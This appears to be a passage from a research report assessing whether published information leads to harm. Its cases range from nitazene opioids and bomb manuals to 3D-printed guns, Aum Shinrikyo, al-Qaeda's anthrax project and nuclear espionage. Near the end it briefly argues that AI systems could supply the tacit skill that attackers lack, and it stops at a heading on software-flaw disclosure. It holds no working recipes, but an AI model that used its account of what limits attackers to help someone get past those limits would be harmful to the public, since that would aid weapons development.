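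Nichols accepts that he "published information that ultimately led to human death". He sees no way to change how chemists publish, although his laboratory once decided not to study or publish on a molecule it knew was very toxic. He worries more about a popular drug that harms people slowly. His laboratory does not test its molecules for safety, and he believes the people who sell them check only whether they kill immediately.

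### Nitazenes: sixty years from laboratory to street

The makers of MTA seem to have acted within a few years of publication. With the nitazenes, a family of extremely potent opioids, the delay was about sixty years. *Nitazenes* (Pereira, Quintas and Neng, 2025) traces them to the pharmaceutical company CIBA, whose chemists made the first ones in the late 1950s while looking for new painkillers. The drugs relieved pain but were highly addictive and could stop people breathing. No country has ever approved one, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Nitazenes*.

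For decades hardly anyone except pharmacologists knew about nitazenes. Pereira and colleagues mention two exceptions: an outbreak in Moscow in 1998 that killed ten people, and a case in Utah in 2003 in which someone made a nitazene for personal use. In 2019, isotonitazene appeared on the illicit market in Europe, Canada and the United States, and dozens of related drugs followed.

Nitazenes are now involved in hundreds of deaths a year in Britain alone. The Office for National Statistics' *Deaths related to drug poisoning, 2025 registrations* counts 52 deaths involving nitazenes in England and Wales in 2023, 195 in 2024 and 150 in 2025. National Records of Scotland's *Drug-related deaths in Scotland, 2025* (2026) counts 247 in Scotland in 2025, or 22% of all drug use deaths there.

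The figures for England and Wales are probably too low, because 22.5% of the drug-poisoning deaths registered in 2025 had no specific substance recorded. They also count deaths by year of registration, and most of the drug-poisoning deaths registered in 2025 had happened earlier. But a drug named on a death certificate is not necessarily the underlying cause of death, and nitazene users have usually taken something else too. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reports 92 deaths involving nitazenes in Tennessee from 2019 to 2023, all of which also involved other substances. Drug Policy Facts' *Growth of Nitazenes in the US's Unregulated Drug Supply* quotes laboratory data from across the United States in which 98.3% of the biological samples that contained a nitazene also contained another substance. The same difficulty arises with MTA, but nitazenes are so potent that they probably contributed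 to most of the deaths.

It is fairly clear that somebody used the old research. Etonitazene, a nitazene that dates from the 1950s, was implicated in 215 of the 247 deaths in the Scottish figures. A chemist could have found it independently only by repeating a search that a drug company abandoned long ago. But today's manufacturers may never have seen the original papers, because once one producer has revived a drug, others can copy the product, learn from former colleagues or read recent studies of seized samples.

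### What the long delay says about publication

If publication alone could cause a nitazene epidemic, one should have started in the 1960s. Pereira and colleagues give three reasons why it arrived decades later. Nitazenes are relatively easy to make without controlled ingredients. A few grams provide thousands of doses, so they are cheap to smuggle. And in the late 2010s governments banned fentanyl and its relatives as a class, which led illicit chemists to search the historical literature for other opioids.

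On this account, the research gave criminals the option of making nitazenes, and demand and the bans gave them a reason to do it. All three may have been necessary for the epidemic. If CIBA had kept its results secret, chemists shut out of the fentanyl trade would still have had a reason to look for a replacement, and drug companies have probably tried and abandoned other opioids. The replacement might have been weaker, in which case publication caused additional deaths, but nobody can say how many.

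Scottish dealers were selling etonitazene in 2025, although it has been under international control since 1961. Avoiding the law therefore can't be the whole explanation either, and the drug's potency and low cost are better explanations.

A comparison within Britain also shows how much nitazene deaths depend on supply. Scotland registered more of them in 2025 than England and Wales, which have about eleven times its population. Differences in drug testing and death registration may explain part of the gap, but access to the scientific literature cannot explain any of it, because people in both places can read the same papers. Most of the victims had probably never heard of the research, and many did not know what they were taking. In *Reducing drug harms requires all of us to act* (2026), Tara Shivaji writes for Scotland's public health agency that nitazenes have contaminated the drug supply.

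The delay makes publication a weak explanation for the timing of the deaths, but it does not show that publication was harmless. A researcher who compared drug deaths in the ten years before and after the first papers would have found no effect, but would have been wrong to conclude that the papers would never cause harm.

### The Justice Department's study of bomb manuals

Unlike drug makers, who want their customers to survive and buy more, people who use bomb-making instructions often intend to kill. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, Congress asked the Attorney General how much bomb-making information was publicly available and whether terrorists had used it. The US Department of Justice (1997) responded with a study by the FBI, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco and Firearms (ATF) and the department's own lawyers.

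A quick search of the Library of Congress found at least 50 publications largely devoted to bomb-making information. Some came from small presses with an obvious interest in violence, but others were serious manuals for soldiers, road builders and farmers. A committee member found more than 110 bomb-making texts through a single website.

The evidence of use was weaker, because in many cases investigators had only found a manual in a suspect's possession. Police searching the home of Walter Leroy Moody, who murdered Judge Robert Vance and the lawyer Robert Robinson with mail bombs in 1989, found a copy of a famous bomb-making book. But Moody had already been convicted in 1972 over an earlier bomb, so he may not have needed a book by then. Investigators also found manuals copied from American books in the possession of people connected with the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, and the department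 inferred that the conspirators had consulted them. It described possession as often "strong circumstantial evidence" of use. That overstates the evidence, because nobody knows how many harmless people owned the same books.

A case from Topeka, Kansas, is much better evidence because the bombs' design and the suspect's confession support each other. The bombs followed the pattern of the one that killed Judge Vance, and the suspect admitted that he had built them from a description in *Reader's Digest*. The description was in a true-crime story in a family magazine, which no restriction on bomb manuals would have covered. The study does not mention any injuries in this case.

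ATF had also counted at least 30 bombings and four attempted bombings between 1985 and June 1996 in which investigators recovered literature that suspects had got from the internet. These were a small share of the thousands of bombings that American police recorded over that period. The count leaves out bombings in which suspects had only printed books or investigators missed the files, but it includes bombings in which the suspects may never have used the literature.

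Bombings in the United States increased almost fourfold between 1984 and 1994, according to an FBI survey. The Justice Department said it had no data on what share of the increase, if any, was due to published instructions. The internet can't have caused much of it, since few Americans were online before the mid-1990s.

The study's clearest case of instructions leading to injury was an accident involving two boys who did not want to hurt anyone. In August 1996, the boys, aged 11 and 14, found instructions for an incendiary mixture on the internet, tried to make it in a kitchen in North Attleboro, Massachusetts, and were badly burned. Children of that age are unlikely to have known how to try without instructions, so the link from information to injury is stronger here than in most of the bombings.

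The department concluded that bomb-making literature may play a significant role in crime. Its cases show that some bombers use such literature, but not how often it makes a difference. Congress still responded to this concern in 1999 with a law against teaching someone to make a bomb while knowing that the person will use it for a crime, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (2013).

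### The "Hit Man" murders

On 3 March 1993, James Perry murdered Mildred Horn, her eight-year-old son Trevor and Trevor's nurse, Janice Saunders, at the Horns' home in Maryland. Mildred's former husband, Lawrence Horn, had hired Perry. An accident had left Trevor paralysed, and the settlement money was in a trust that would pass to Lawrence if both Trevor and Mildred died.

Perry owned *Hit Man*, a 130-page manual for contract killers. *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment* (Hauprich, 1999) reports that Perry ordered it from its publisher, Paladin Press, and received it in January 1992, more than a year before the murders. Police found a copy in his apartment after his arrest. According to Westword's *Death Sentences*, prosecutors found 22 similarities between the book and the crime.

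This is good evidence that Perry used the book. He had it well before the murders, and the murders resembled its instructions. But the strength of this evidence depends on how unusual the similarities were, since many careful killers would avoid leaving fingerprints even if they hadn't read a book about it.

The publisher also conceded that it had "assisted" Perry and had intended criminals to use the book. This sounds like a confession, but Hauprich explains that the publisher made the concession only so that a judge could decide whether the constitutional right to free speech protected it in any case. It reserved the right to dispute the same facts later, so its concession is poor evidence of what caused the murders. (An appeals court let the victims' families sue.)

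Perry probably did not need *Hit Man* in order to kill. Mental Floss' *Strong Words* says that he had been in prison for armed robbery in the 1970s, and that Thomas Turner, a cousin of Lawrence Horn whom he met there, referred Horn to him. Finding clients was one of the book's subjects, but Perry got this client through a prison acquaintance. Horn supplied the motive and the money. The book may not have contained rare expertise either. According to Middle Tennessee State University, some people believe the author was a Florida woman who first wrote it as a crime novel.

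*Hit Man* may have contributed in a less technical way, by presenting murder as a career. This could have encouraged Perry to take the job, or made him confident that he would get away with it, though police caught both him and Horn. The same editors' *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (2013) says that he hoped the murders would start a contract killing business. If the manual did influence him in this way, its main danger was as a role model hazard.

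Paladin sold about 13,000 copies of the book over roughly ten years. This triple murder is the famous case, but even if there were several others that nobody connected with the book, only a tiny share of its buyers killed anyone. Owning the book is therefore very weak evidence that someone is dangerous, though the low rate doesn't excuse a publisher that set out to help murderers.

### Boston and Manchester

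On 15 April 2013, two bombs planted by the brothers Tamerlan and Dzhokhar Tsarnaev killed three people and injured more than 260 at the Boston Marathon. Investigators found copies of *Inspire*, an English-language magazine published by al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen, among the brothers' computer files. Its first issue, from 2010, contained instructions for a home-made bomb similar to those used in Boston. Officials told reporters that Dzhokhar had said in his hospital bed that he and his brother used the magazine.

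The files, the resemblance and the reported admission together make it probable that the brothers used *Inspire*. It is less clear that the magazine was enough to let them build the bombs. Prosecutors argued in a 2014 court filing that the bombs were relatively sophisticated, and that the brothers would have had difficulty building them without training or help. The prosecutors had a reason to argue this, since they were defending the FBI's decision to question Dzhokhar urgently about possible accomplices. Tamerlan had spent about six months in the Russian republic of Dagestan in 2012, but there is no public proof that anyone there taught him to make bombs.

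Other instructions were also easy to find, and terrorists had used bombs of this general type before *Inspire* existed. The magazine may have mattered more for combining a simple method with a justification for using it on a crowd, which instructions alone would not have given the brothers. It did so in English, for readers who already sympathised with al-Qaeda.

Salman Abedi killed 22 people at Manchester Arena on 22 May 2017 with a bomb that he and his brother Hashem had prepared. Instructions were available online, and Sir John Saunders, who chaired the public inquiry into the bombing, did not rule out that the brothers had used them. But he concluded in 2023 that they had probably also had some training or help in person, most likely in Libya, where they had spent time before the attack.

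If Saunders is right, removing the online material might not have prevented the bombing. It still might have, because a little training can make instructions usable without replacing them. His finding was a judgement of likelihood, and he heard some of the intelligence evidence in private, so outsiders can't fully check how he weighed the online material against the training.

### Homemade and printed guns

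Published gun designs are a more recent concern because home 3D printers can turn a computer file into a solid part. On 9 October 2019, Stephan Balliet tried to break into a synagogue in Halle, Germany, where about 50 people were marking Yom Kippur. The door held, and he shot dead a woman passing by and a man in a nearby kebab shop. He broadcast the attack online.

Balliet had made most of his weapons himself, and some had printed parts. At least one followed a design that a British gun-rights activist had published in the 1990s. In a document he posted before the attack, he said one of his aims was to prove that improvised weapons worked. He killed two people with his weapons, but they jammed repeatedly, and his own video shows potential victims escaping as a result. A German court sentenced him to life in prison in 2020.

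The published design clearly influenced how Balliet attacked, but he might have attacked without it. He was a committed antisemite who might have looked for an illegal factory-made gun, which would probably have been more reliable. The homemade designs may therefore have reduced the number of deaths if he would otherwise have used a working rifle, but they increased it if he would otherwise have used a knife.

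On 8 July 2022, Tetsuya Yamagami shot and killed the former prime minister Shinzo Abe in Nara, Japan, with a gun he had built himself. Police said he told them he had learned how to build it from online videos. He admitted the killing at his trial, and the Nara District Court sentenced him to life in prison in January 2026. Very few people in Japan can get a gun, so a killer who builds one there is less likely to have had a better weapon available.

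Instructions probably made more difference to Yamagami than to Balliet, but he also had some weapons training from about three years in Japan's navy, and he spent many months building and test-firing guns before the murder. He wanted to kill Abe because of a long-standing grievance against the Unification Church, to which his mother had given large sums of money, and not because of the videos.

### Can a manual replace practice?

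Yamagami's months of testing fit an argument that the political scientist Michael Kenney made in *Beyond the Internet* (2010). Kenney distinguishes *techne*, technical knowledge that can be written down, from *mētis*, practical skill gained from experience. A manual can pass on only *techne*. Someone who has read how to build a bomb still has to judge whether the materials are right, notice when something is going wrong and adapt when a component isn't available. Kenney argues that people learn these things by doing them, preferably beside someone who already can, so the internet is a poor substitute for a training camp. State weapons programmes have had the same problem with tacit knowledge on a larger scale.

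Failed attacks suggest that access to information is not enough to build a working bomb. In June 2007, Bilal Abdulla, a doctor, and Kafeel Ahmed, an engineer, left two car bombs in central London. Neither bomb exploded, although both men were well educated and could easily look up information. Written instructions can also be wrong or incomplete. The US Department of Justice found an internet user who complained in 1996 that he had tried a recipe someone else had posted and "nearly blew my arms off".

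Training does not guarantee success, however. Prosecutors said the leader of the men who tried to bomb London's transport system on 21 July 2005 had trained in Pakistan, but the group's bombs also failed.

The best reply to Kenney is that an attacker can kill people without being skilled. David Copeland, a neo-Nazi, set off three nail bombs in London in April 1999, killing three people and injuring well over a hundred. He told police that he had worked alone from instructions he found on the internet. He gave up on his first attempt because it was too difficult, and later tried a simpler design. Kenney would predict the first failure, but the later bombings show that a determined person can get round a lack of skill by choosing something easier.

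Even simpler attacks need no manual. In July 2016, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, far more than died in most of the bombings for which police found instructions. Kenney acknowledges that amateurs are dangerous, and titled another article from the same year *"Dumb" Yet Deadly*.

These cases suggest that manuals make the most difference to people who can follow instructions but could not have worked out the method themselves. An expert can manage without a manual, and a beginner will probably fail or get hurt even with one, like the two boys in Massachusetts. Nobody knows how many people are in the middle group, or how many of them want to kill. More people can follow an easier method, but they are also more likely to think of it without help.

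### Comparing the cases

The table applies the same questions to each case. "Necessary" means necessary for the harm that occurred. Several answers are judgements rather than established facts.

| Case | Was use shown? | Was the information necessary? | Was another source at hand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTA | Probably, from the choice of molecule | Probably for this drug, not for selling a substitute for ecstasy | Research on other ecstasy-like drugs |
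| Nitazenes | Very probably, at least for the first makers | Probably for these drugs, along with demand and bans | Possibly research on other abandoned opioids |
| Topeka bombs | Yes, by confession and resemblance | Doubtful | Many manuals |
| Burned boys in Massachusetts | Yes, according to investigators | Probably | Other websites |
| *Hit Man* murders | Yes, by purchase and similarities | Doubtful | Perry's criminal experience |
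| Copeland's bombs | Yes, by his own account | Probably, in some form | Other manuals, but no known teacher |
| Boston Marathon | Probably | Possibly for the design | Other instructions, perhaps a teacher |
| Manchester Arena | Not established | Doubtful | Probably training in Libya |
| Halle | Yes, from the gun's design | Probably for that gun, not for an attack | Perhaps an illegal gun |
| Shinzo Abe | Yes, by his own account | Probably for the gun | Few real guns, but other instructions |

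It is often easier to show that someone used information than that they needed it. The information seems most necessary where the person had no teacher and little relevant experience, as with Copeland and the two boys. Those are the cases where removing *all* such instructions from public view might have prevented the injuries.

Removing a single text would usually have had much less effect, because the other source was often another publication. If the suspect in Topeka had never seen the magazine, he could have used any of dozens of books, some of which were written to help farmers and engineers use explosives safely. MTA may be the exception, because if no other laboratory had reported that rats responded to it as they did to ecstasy, three papers from one research group were the only reason to make it.

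## Has open knowledge led to biological, chemical or nuclear weapons?

Published knowledge has helped people make chemical weapons that killed, and it has led others to make attempts that failed. No group is known to have used published knowledge alone to build a nuclear weapon or to kill large numbers of people with a disease. The states that built such weapons also had money, laboratories and trained staff, and the Soviet Union had spies.

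Some of the best-known claims that information led to weapons programmes are about warnings that contained no instructions. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) claims that the Geneva Protocol, a 1925 treaty against chemical and biological warfare, inspired Japan to develop biological weapons, and that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own programme. It cites later works for both claims, but the evidence for the second is much better.

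### Did a ban give Japan the idea?

Japan built biological weapons and killed people with them. Shiro Ishii, an army doctor and microbiologist, ran a network of laboratories, including Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria, whose staff experimented on prisoners and attacked Chinese cities. The death toll is uncertain. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army's Biological Warfare Program*, documents 850 deaths in the experiments by July 1943. Harris (1999), in *Japanese Medical Atrocities in World War II*, estimates that 10,000 to 12,000 people died in laboratories and perhaps 250,000 in field tests and the epidemics that followed.

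The evidence for a link to the treaty is much weaker. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025), Ishii read the Japanese delegation's report on the Protocol and argued that biological weapons must have great potential, or nobody would have banned them. The review cites no source for this story. Tsuneishi, who spent thirty years studying the programme, writes only that "it is said" that the Protocol convinced Ishii. The oldest official document on Unit 731 that Tsuneishi knows of is an April 1936 memo about army organisation in Manchuria, so it is little evidence of what Ishii thought eleven years earlier.

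The dates do fit, since Harris says in *Japanese Biomedical Experimentation During the World-War-II Era* that Ishii believed in germ warfare by 1926. But Harris's account of the programme's origins doesn't mention the Protocol. It emphasises Ishii's ambition, his powerful patrons and the seizure of Manchuria, which gave him a secluded place to experiment on people.

Ishii could also have got the idea elsewhere. German agents had tried to infect enemy horses during the First World War, and The Trench's *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (2025) describes how the League of Nations had been studying future chemical and bacteriological threats since the early 1920s. Ishii was completing a doctorate in microbiology and would have known without the treaty that germs can kill. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* adds that he studied other countries' efforts and warned that Japan might fall behind,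 an argument he could have made without any ban.

If the story is true, the Protocol was an attention hazard that gave one persuasive man, Ishii, a motive but did not tell him how to make a weapon. He began experimenting on people in Tokyo in about 1930, and by the end of 1939 his network had 10,045 staff. Published science probably contributed more than the treaty, because Ishii recruited bacteriologists and pathologists from leading universities. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* (Rappert, 2014) notes that state weapons programmes have repeatedly drawn on the latest understanding of disease. However, a programme that draws on a whole science doesn't depend on any one paper.

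### Al-Qaeda and the American warnings

After an American bombing raid on Kabul in November 2001, a looter sold a computer containing al-Qaeda files to the *Wall Street Journal* for $1,100. American officials confirmed that the files were authentic, according to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*. One was a private memo dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, who became Osama bin Laden's deputy, to Muhammad Atef, a senior military commander.

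In a message quoted in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, Zawahiri told Atef that al-Qaeda had become aware of these weapons only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that people could make them simply, from easily available materials. He had no obvious reason to mislead Atef, so the message is better evidence than a public boast or a confession in custody.

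The memo does not say which warnings he meant. The Combating Terrorism Center article suggests he may have meant a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, the US Secretary of Defense. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. George Tenet, a former CIA director, instead traced al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction to a 1995 nerve gas attack in Tokyo.

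Al-Qaeda wanted such weapons before Cohen's appearance. Jamal al-Fadl, a former member, testified in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in Sudan in the early 1990s. Harmouch (2026) says that years before the attacks of September 2001, its leaders regarded acquiring these weapons as an obligation, and that bin Laden called it a "Muslim religious duty". The Jamestown Foundation's *Al-Qaeda's WMD Strategy Prior to the U.S. Intervention in Afghanistan* describes a manuscript about the group's internal debates over these weapons, supposedly written by a member of its ruling council. The American warnings therefore probably directed an existing ambition towards biological weapons.

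They also led Zawahiri and Atef to begin a project in May 1999, with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri collected references to scientific articles, but told Atef that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach. They recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, who failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax, and later a Malaysian with a bachelor's degree in science. The American-led invasion in October 2001 forced the group to abandon its laboratory in Kandahar.

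Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former CIA officer, takes the project more seriously. According to the Deccan Herald, he says al-Qaeda did acquire deadly strains before September 2001. A Belfer Center paper calls the project sophisticated and says its aim was a mass-casualty attack in the United States. An American presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the work was more advanced than analysts had thought, but questioned the reliability of some of the reports. Even on the more alarming account, al-Qaeda never had a finished weapon.

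The warnings were also partly false, because such weapons were not simple to make. The exaggeration may have made the project attractive, but it may also have encouraged al-Qaeda to spend time on something it could not do. If officials had accurately described the work as very hard, Zawahiri would have had less reason to try.

### Can beginners design an atomic bomb?

The best test of what open literature can provide was the Nth Country Experiment, run from 1964 to 1967 by the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a nuclear weapons design laboratory in Livermore, California. The laboratory asked a few young physicists to design a bomb using only unclassified information. "Nth country" meant whichever state might acquire nuclear weapons next.

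David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden later replaced Pipkorn. All three had recent physics doctorates but no experience with weapons. They rejected the simpler of the two known bomb types because designing it would have been too easy to prove much. When they needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and Livermore staff worked out what the result would have been. After about three person-years, they had a detailed design on paper.

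The government has blacked out much of the public version of the laboratory's report, including its assessment of the design. Dobson and Selden later said they had been told the design would have worked, with an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. If so, the secrecy of the basic design was already a weak barrier in the 1960s, at least for trained physicists.

The experiment tested whether the physicists could design a bomb, not whether they could build one, and nobody made any components. It assumed that the country already had the nuclear material, which is usually the hardest and most expensive part, and people who could shape it and handle explosives. The Livermore staff also gave the physicists experimental results that a real country would have had to produce for itself, with the delays and mistakes that involves. The physicists knew from the start that a bomb was possible, unlike the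 scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme.

### How much time did the spies save?

Soviet spies obtained far more detail than published sources contained. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed their first atomic bombs, gave Moscow a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was essentially a copy of it.

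A committee of the US Congress concluded in 1951 that the spies had advanced the Soviet programme by at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in his 1994 book *Stalin and the Bomb*, judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one, which implies that the intelligence saved roughly two or three years. The best evidence that Soviet scientists could have managed alone is a bomb of their own design, tested in 1951, which was lighter than their copy of the American bomb and about twice as powerful.

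Estimates of how much time the spies saved vary partly because the Soviet project had to do several tasks at once. Soviet scientists needed both a design and enough plutonium, and they were short of the uranium to make it. If the plutonium would not have been ready until 1949 anyway, a design that arrived in 1945 could have saved time only if they would otherwise have finished their own after 1949. Holloway reports that Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, thought uranium captured in Germany had saved about a year, but that year can't simply be added to the time the spies saved.

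Espionage was therefore a cause of the Soviet Union having a bomb as early as 1949. Without spies, it probably would not have had one by August of that year, but it almost certainly would have had one by 1955. An estimate of the years espionage saved can support a claim about injuries only if the bomb caused harm during the extra years the Soviet Union had it.

When Judge Irving Kaufman sentenced Julius and Ethel Rosenberg to death for espionage in 1951, he said that their crime had caused the Korean War, which had already produced more than 50,000 casualties. The timing is consistent with his claim, since Stalin approved the North Korean invasion a few months after the Soviet atomic test. But the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from South Korea also made an invasion look safer. And the Rosenbergs' information about the bomb was minor compared with what Fuchs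 supplied, so it is unlikely to have caused the war.

Open publication contributed to the Soviet project too. In August 1945, the American government published the Smyth Report, an official history of the Manhattan Project, and Soviet officials had it translated for their own scientists. The report left out the bomb's design but described which approaches had worked. In 1942, the physicist Georgy Flerov had already inferred that the Americans were working on a bomb, because their leading researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to say so. Spies had already told Moscow about British research, so his letter was probably not decisive.

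### Aum Shinrikyo: success with chemistry, failure with germs

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the most informative case of a private group because it tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. It had wealth, university-trained members and legal protection as a religious organisation. Its members released sarin, a nerve agent, in Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. They released it again on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. The cult's attacks with germs and toxins did no known harm.

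Richard Danzig, Marc Sageman and their colleagues interviewed former members of the cult, some of them on death row, for a 2011 study, *Aum Shinrikyo*. The cult's chief chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, had a postgraduate degree in organic chemistry and made sarin by working from published literature. That literature was enough for someone with his training to make a lethal substance in small amounts.

Open knowledge wasn't enough to run a factory. The cult built a large plant to produce sarin by the tonne, but it had repeated leaks and accidents and never worked as planned. On 1 January 1995, a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the leaders hurriedly destroyed their stock. To attack the subway in March, they had to make a new batch in a rush. It was impure, and they had only a crude way of releasing it. The newspaper report therefore probably saved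 lives, although it also warned the cult that the police were getting close.

Published science helped the cult's biological programme far less. Its leader, Seiichi Endo, had studied virology but had little experience of the work the cult needed. The Combating Terrorism Center article says that the cult acquired only a harmless strain of anthrax, of a kind used in vaccines, and that its preparation was too weak and too thick to spread well. The cult's scientists could not turn the textbook knowledge that anthrax is deadly into a weapon, and they seem to have been slow to understand why they were failing.

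Danzig and his colleagues concluded that chemical weapons are probably easier than biological ones for a group like this. They also warned against taking comfort from the cult's failures, comparing the risk to Russian roulette, in which several empty chambers are no evidence that the next one is empty. A different biologist might have avoided some of Endo's mistakes. The cult's members were loyal to a leader who believed in his own prophecies, which made it hard for anyone to tell him that a project was not working. With only one such group to study, nobody can say how much of the failure came from a lack of skill and how much from bad management.

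The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for Iraq's weapons, described insurgents who recruited chemists but could not make the agents they wanted. Tsuchiya's success shows that published chemistry can be enough for a capable chemist with time, money and a private laboratory, but not that most groups could repeat it.

### Skills that are hard to write down

Tacit knowledge explains many of these difficulties. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi studied it in a 1995 article, partly by interviewing American bomb designers. The designers used computer models, but said that a newcomer needed years of experience to judge when to trust one. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if everyone stopped designing nuclear weapons and no new generation learned how, the weapons would to some extent be "uninvented". Future scientists could still read the documents, but they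 would have to redevelop the skills.

Britain and Libya both had detailed information about nuclear weapons, but neither could build one quickly. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos during the Second World War, yet Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and did not test one until October 1952. Libya bought equipment and weapon drawings from the network of the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan, but it was still far from having a bomb when it gave up its programme in 2003, and much of the equipment was in boxes.

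A lack of tacit knowledge seems to delay determined states more than it stops them. The Soviet Union withdrew its nuclear advisers from China by 1960, and China still tested a bomb in 1964. States can keep failing for years while their scientists learn, but a terrorist group may run out of money, lose its hiding place or get caught before it succeeds.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made a similar argument about biology in her 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons*. Living organisms vary, so small differences in handling can ruin the work. She describes how the Soviet Union moved production of an anthrax weapon to a new plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan. The staff had the original documents and help from experienced colleagues, but still took about five years to succeed.

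Ouagrham-Gormley considers organisation as important as individual skill. Scientists learn from each other by working together and discussing their failures, which secrecy makes difficult. A manager who divides a project into isolated teams to prevent leaks also prevents the teams from helping each other. Terrorists need secrecy even more, and they can't easily ask an outside expert why an experiment went wrong.

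Even Ishii, with thousands of staff, found biological warfare harder than he had expected. A plague attack on the city of Ningbo in October 1940 killed 106 people, and Tsuneishi calls it a military failure given the risk to the aircraft. The following February, Ishii told a superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think". In a 1942 campaign, more than 1,700 Japanese soldiers died, mostly of cholera, after their own army had spread disease in the area.

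### Could machines and services replace the missing skill?

Much of this evidence is decades old, and technology can make a skill unnecessary. Few people who take photographs today could develop film, for example. In biology, companies now make DNA to order, machines carry out routine steps that technicians once did by hand, and contract laboratories perform experiments for customers. An AI model might also answer questions about what went wrong in a particular attempt, which a manual can't do. Lewis and colleagues list reliance on tacit knowledge among the possible ways to limit misuse, but they warn that this protection may not last as science becomes more accessible.

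This is a serious objection to any argument that the barrier is permanent. If an attacker can't use published information because he lacks a skill, a machine that supplies the skill makes old publications more dangerous. People may start using a discovery long after it is published, as they did with the nitazenes.

Even with automation, people still have to choose the right service, recognise a bad result and keep a group together under pressure. A company that makes DNA or runs experiments can also refuse an order or report it. Trials that measure how well novices perform laboratory tasks with AI cover only some of these steps. They can show that one barrier is lower, but an attacker would still have to overcome the others.

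### The record of biological attacks

There have been very few biological attacks by private groups, and the best-documented cases had different causes.

| Case | Known harm | Main source of the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Rajneesh commune, Oregon, 1984 | 751 people ill, no deaths | Its own medical laboratory and trained staff |
| Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme, 1990s | None | University-trained members and published science |
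| Al-Qaeda's anthrax project, 1999–2001 | None, and no attack | Published science and recruited specialists |
| Anthrax letters, United States, 2001 | 5 deaths, 17 other infections | A government laboratory, according to the FBI |

The anthrax letters were the only attack of the four that killed anyone. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for many years. He killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove where the anthrax came from. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, say that access to samples in a research laboratory and experience of growing anthrax there made the attack possible. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the samples and experience that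 Aum and al-Qaeda lacked, and did not need a published paper to get them.

Manheim and Lewis list 71 events, most of them accidents, in which people exposed themselves, others or animals to dangerous pathogens. By their count, an accidental release from a Soviet weapons facility at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 100 people, about twenty times as many as the anthrax letters did. They also attribute at least 82 deaths in Rhodesia in the late 1970s to the deliberate use of anthrax and other agents, but other researchers dispute that the epidemic was deliberate. The list covers only especially dangerous pathogens, so it leaves out the Oregon attack, in which the commune's members used salmonella.

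Manheim and Lewis call their list a generous underestimate of the true number of events. Governments hide illegal weapons programmes, laboratories have reasons not to report accidents, and an attack with a common disease may look like a natural outbreak. Doctors and police first blamed the Oregon outbreak on poor hygiene. Investigators established that it was an attack only about a year later, after the commune's leader accused his own followers.

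The small number of known attacks is still good evidence that such attacks are neither easy nor common. Millions of people have studied biology, and thousands have joined violent groups. If published knowledge were enough for a mass-casualty attack, and many people wanted to carry one out, there should have been some by now. But it is unclear from the record whether people have lacked the ability or the interest, since most terrorists have guns and explosives they already know how to use.

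The historical record also cannot rule out a rare disaster. If no private group killed 1,000 people with a biological weapon in the 50 years from 1975, and the chance of such an attack was the same every year, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the annual chance was below about 6%. But a 6% annual chance would mean a nearly even chance of at least one attack in the next ten years, far above what most people would accept for an event of that size. The calculation also assumes that the next decade will resemble the last five, which people who worry about automation and AI deny.

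The best-known disputes over publishing biology research involved papers on mousepox, H5N1 influenza and botulinum toxin. There is no public evidence that any attacker has used this research. However, the papers all appeared after 2000, so there has been much less time for someone to misuse them than there was with the nitazene papers.

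## Does publishing a software flaw put lives at risk?

Publishing a software flaw can lead to attacks within days, and attacks on hospitals have probably killed patients. Showing that a particular publication led to a particular death is much harder, because researchers have studied the link between publication and attacks separately from the link between attacks and deaths.

The chain of events that can harm a patient starts with a vulnerability, a mistake in a program that lets outsiders do something its makers did not intend. Someone discloses the vulnerability, and someone writes an exploit, which is code that uses it. Criminals then use the exploit to break into a hospital's network, often to install ransomware, which locks files until the hospital pays. Staff lose access to scans, records and test results, so a patient may get the wrong treatment or wait too long for the right one.

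The early steps between publishing a flaw and physical harm are unusually well recorded. Most publicly known flaws have a reference number and a disclosure date. Antivirus programs on millions of computers report the malicious files they find, and security companies run decoy servers that log attempts to break in. Because an exploit works only against particular flaws, an analyst who examines it can usually tell which flaw the attacker knew about. Nobody has comparable records of who read a bomb manual and what they did next. The evidence is weaker for the later steps, because hospitals record deaths but seldom know whether a missing scan caused one.

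### Attacks before and after disclosure

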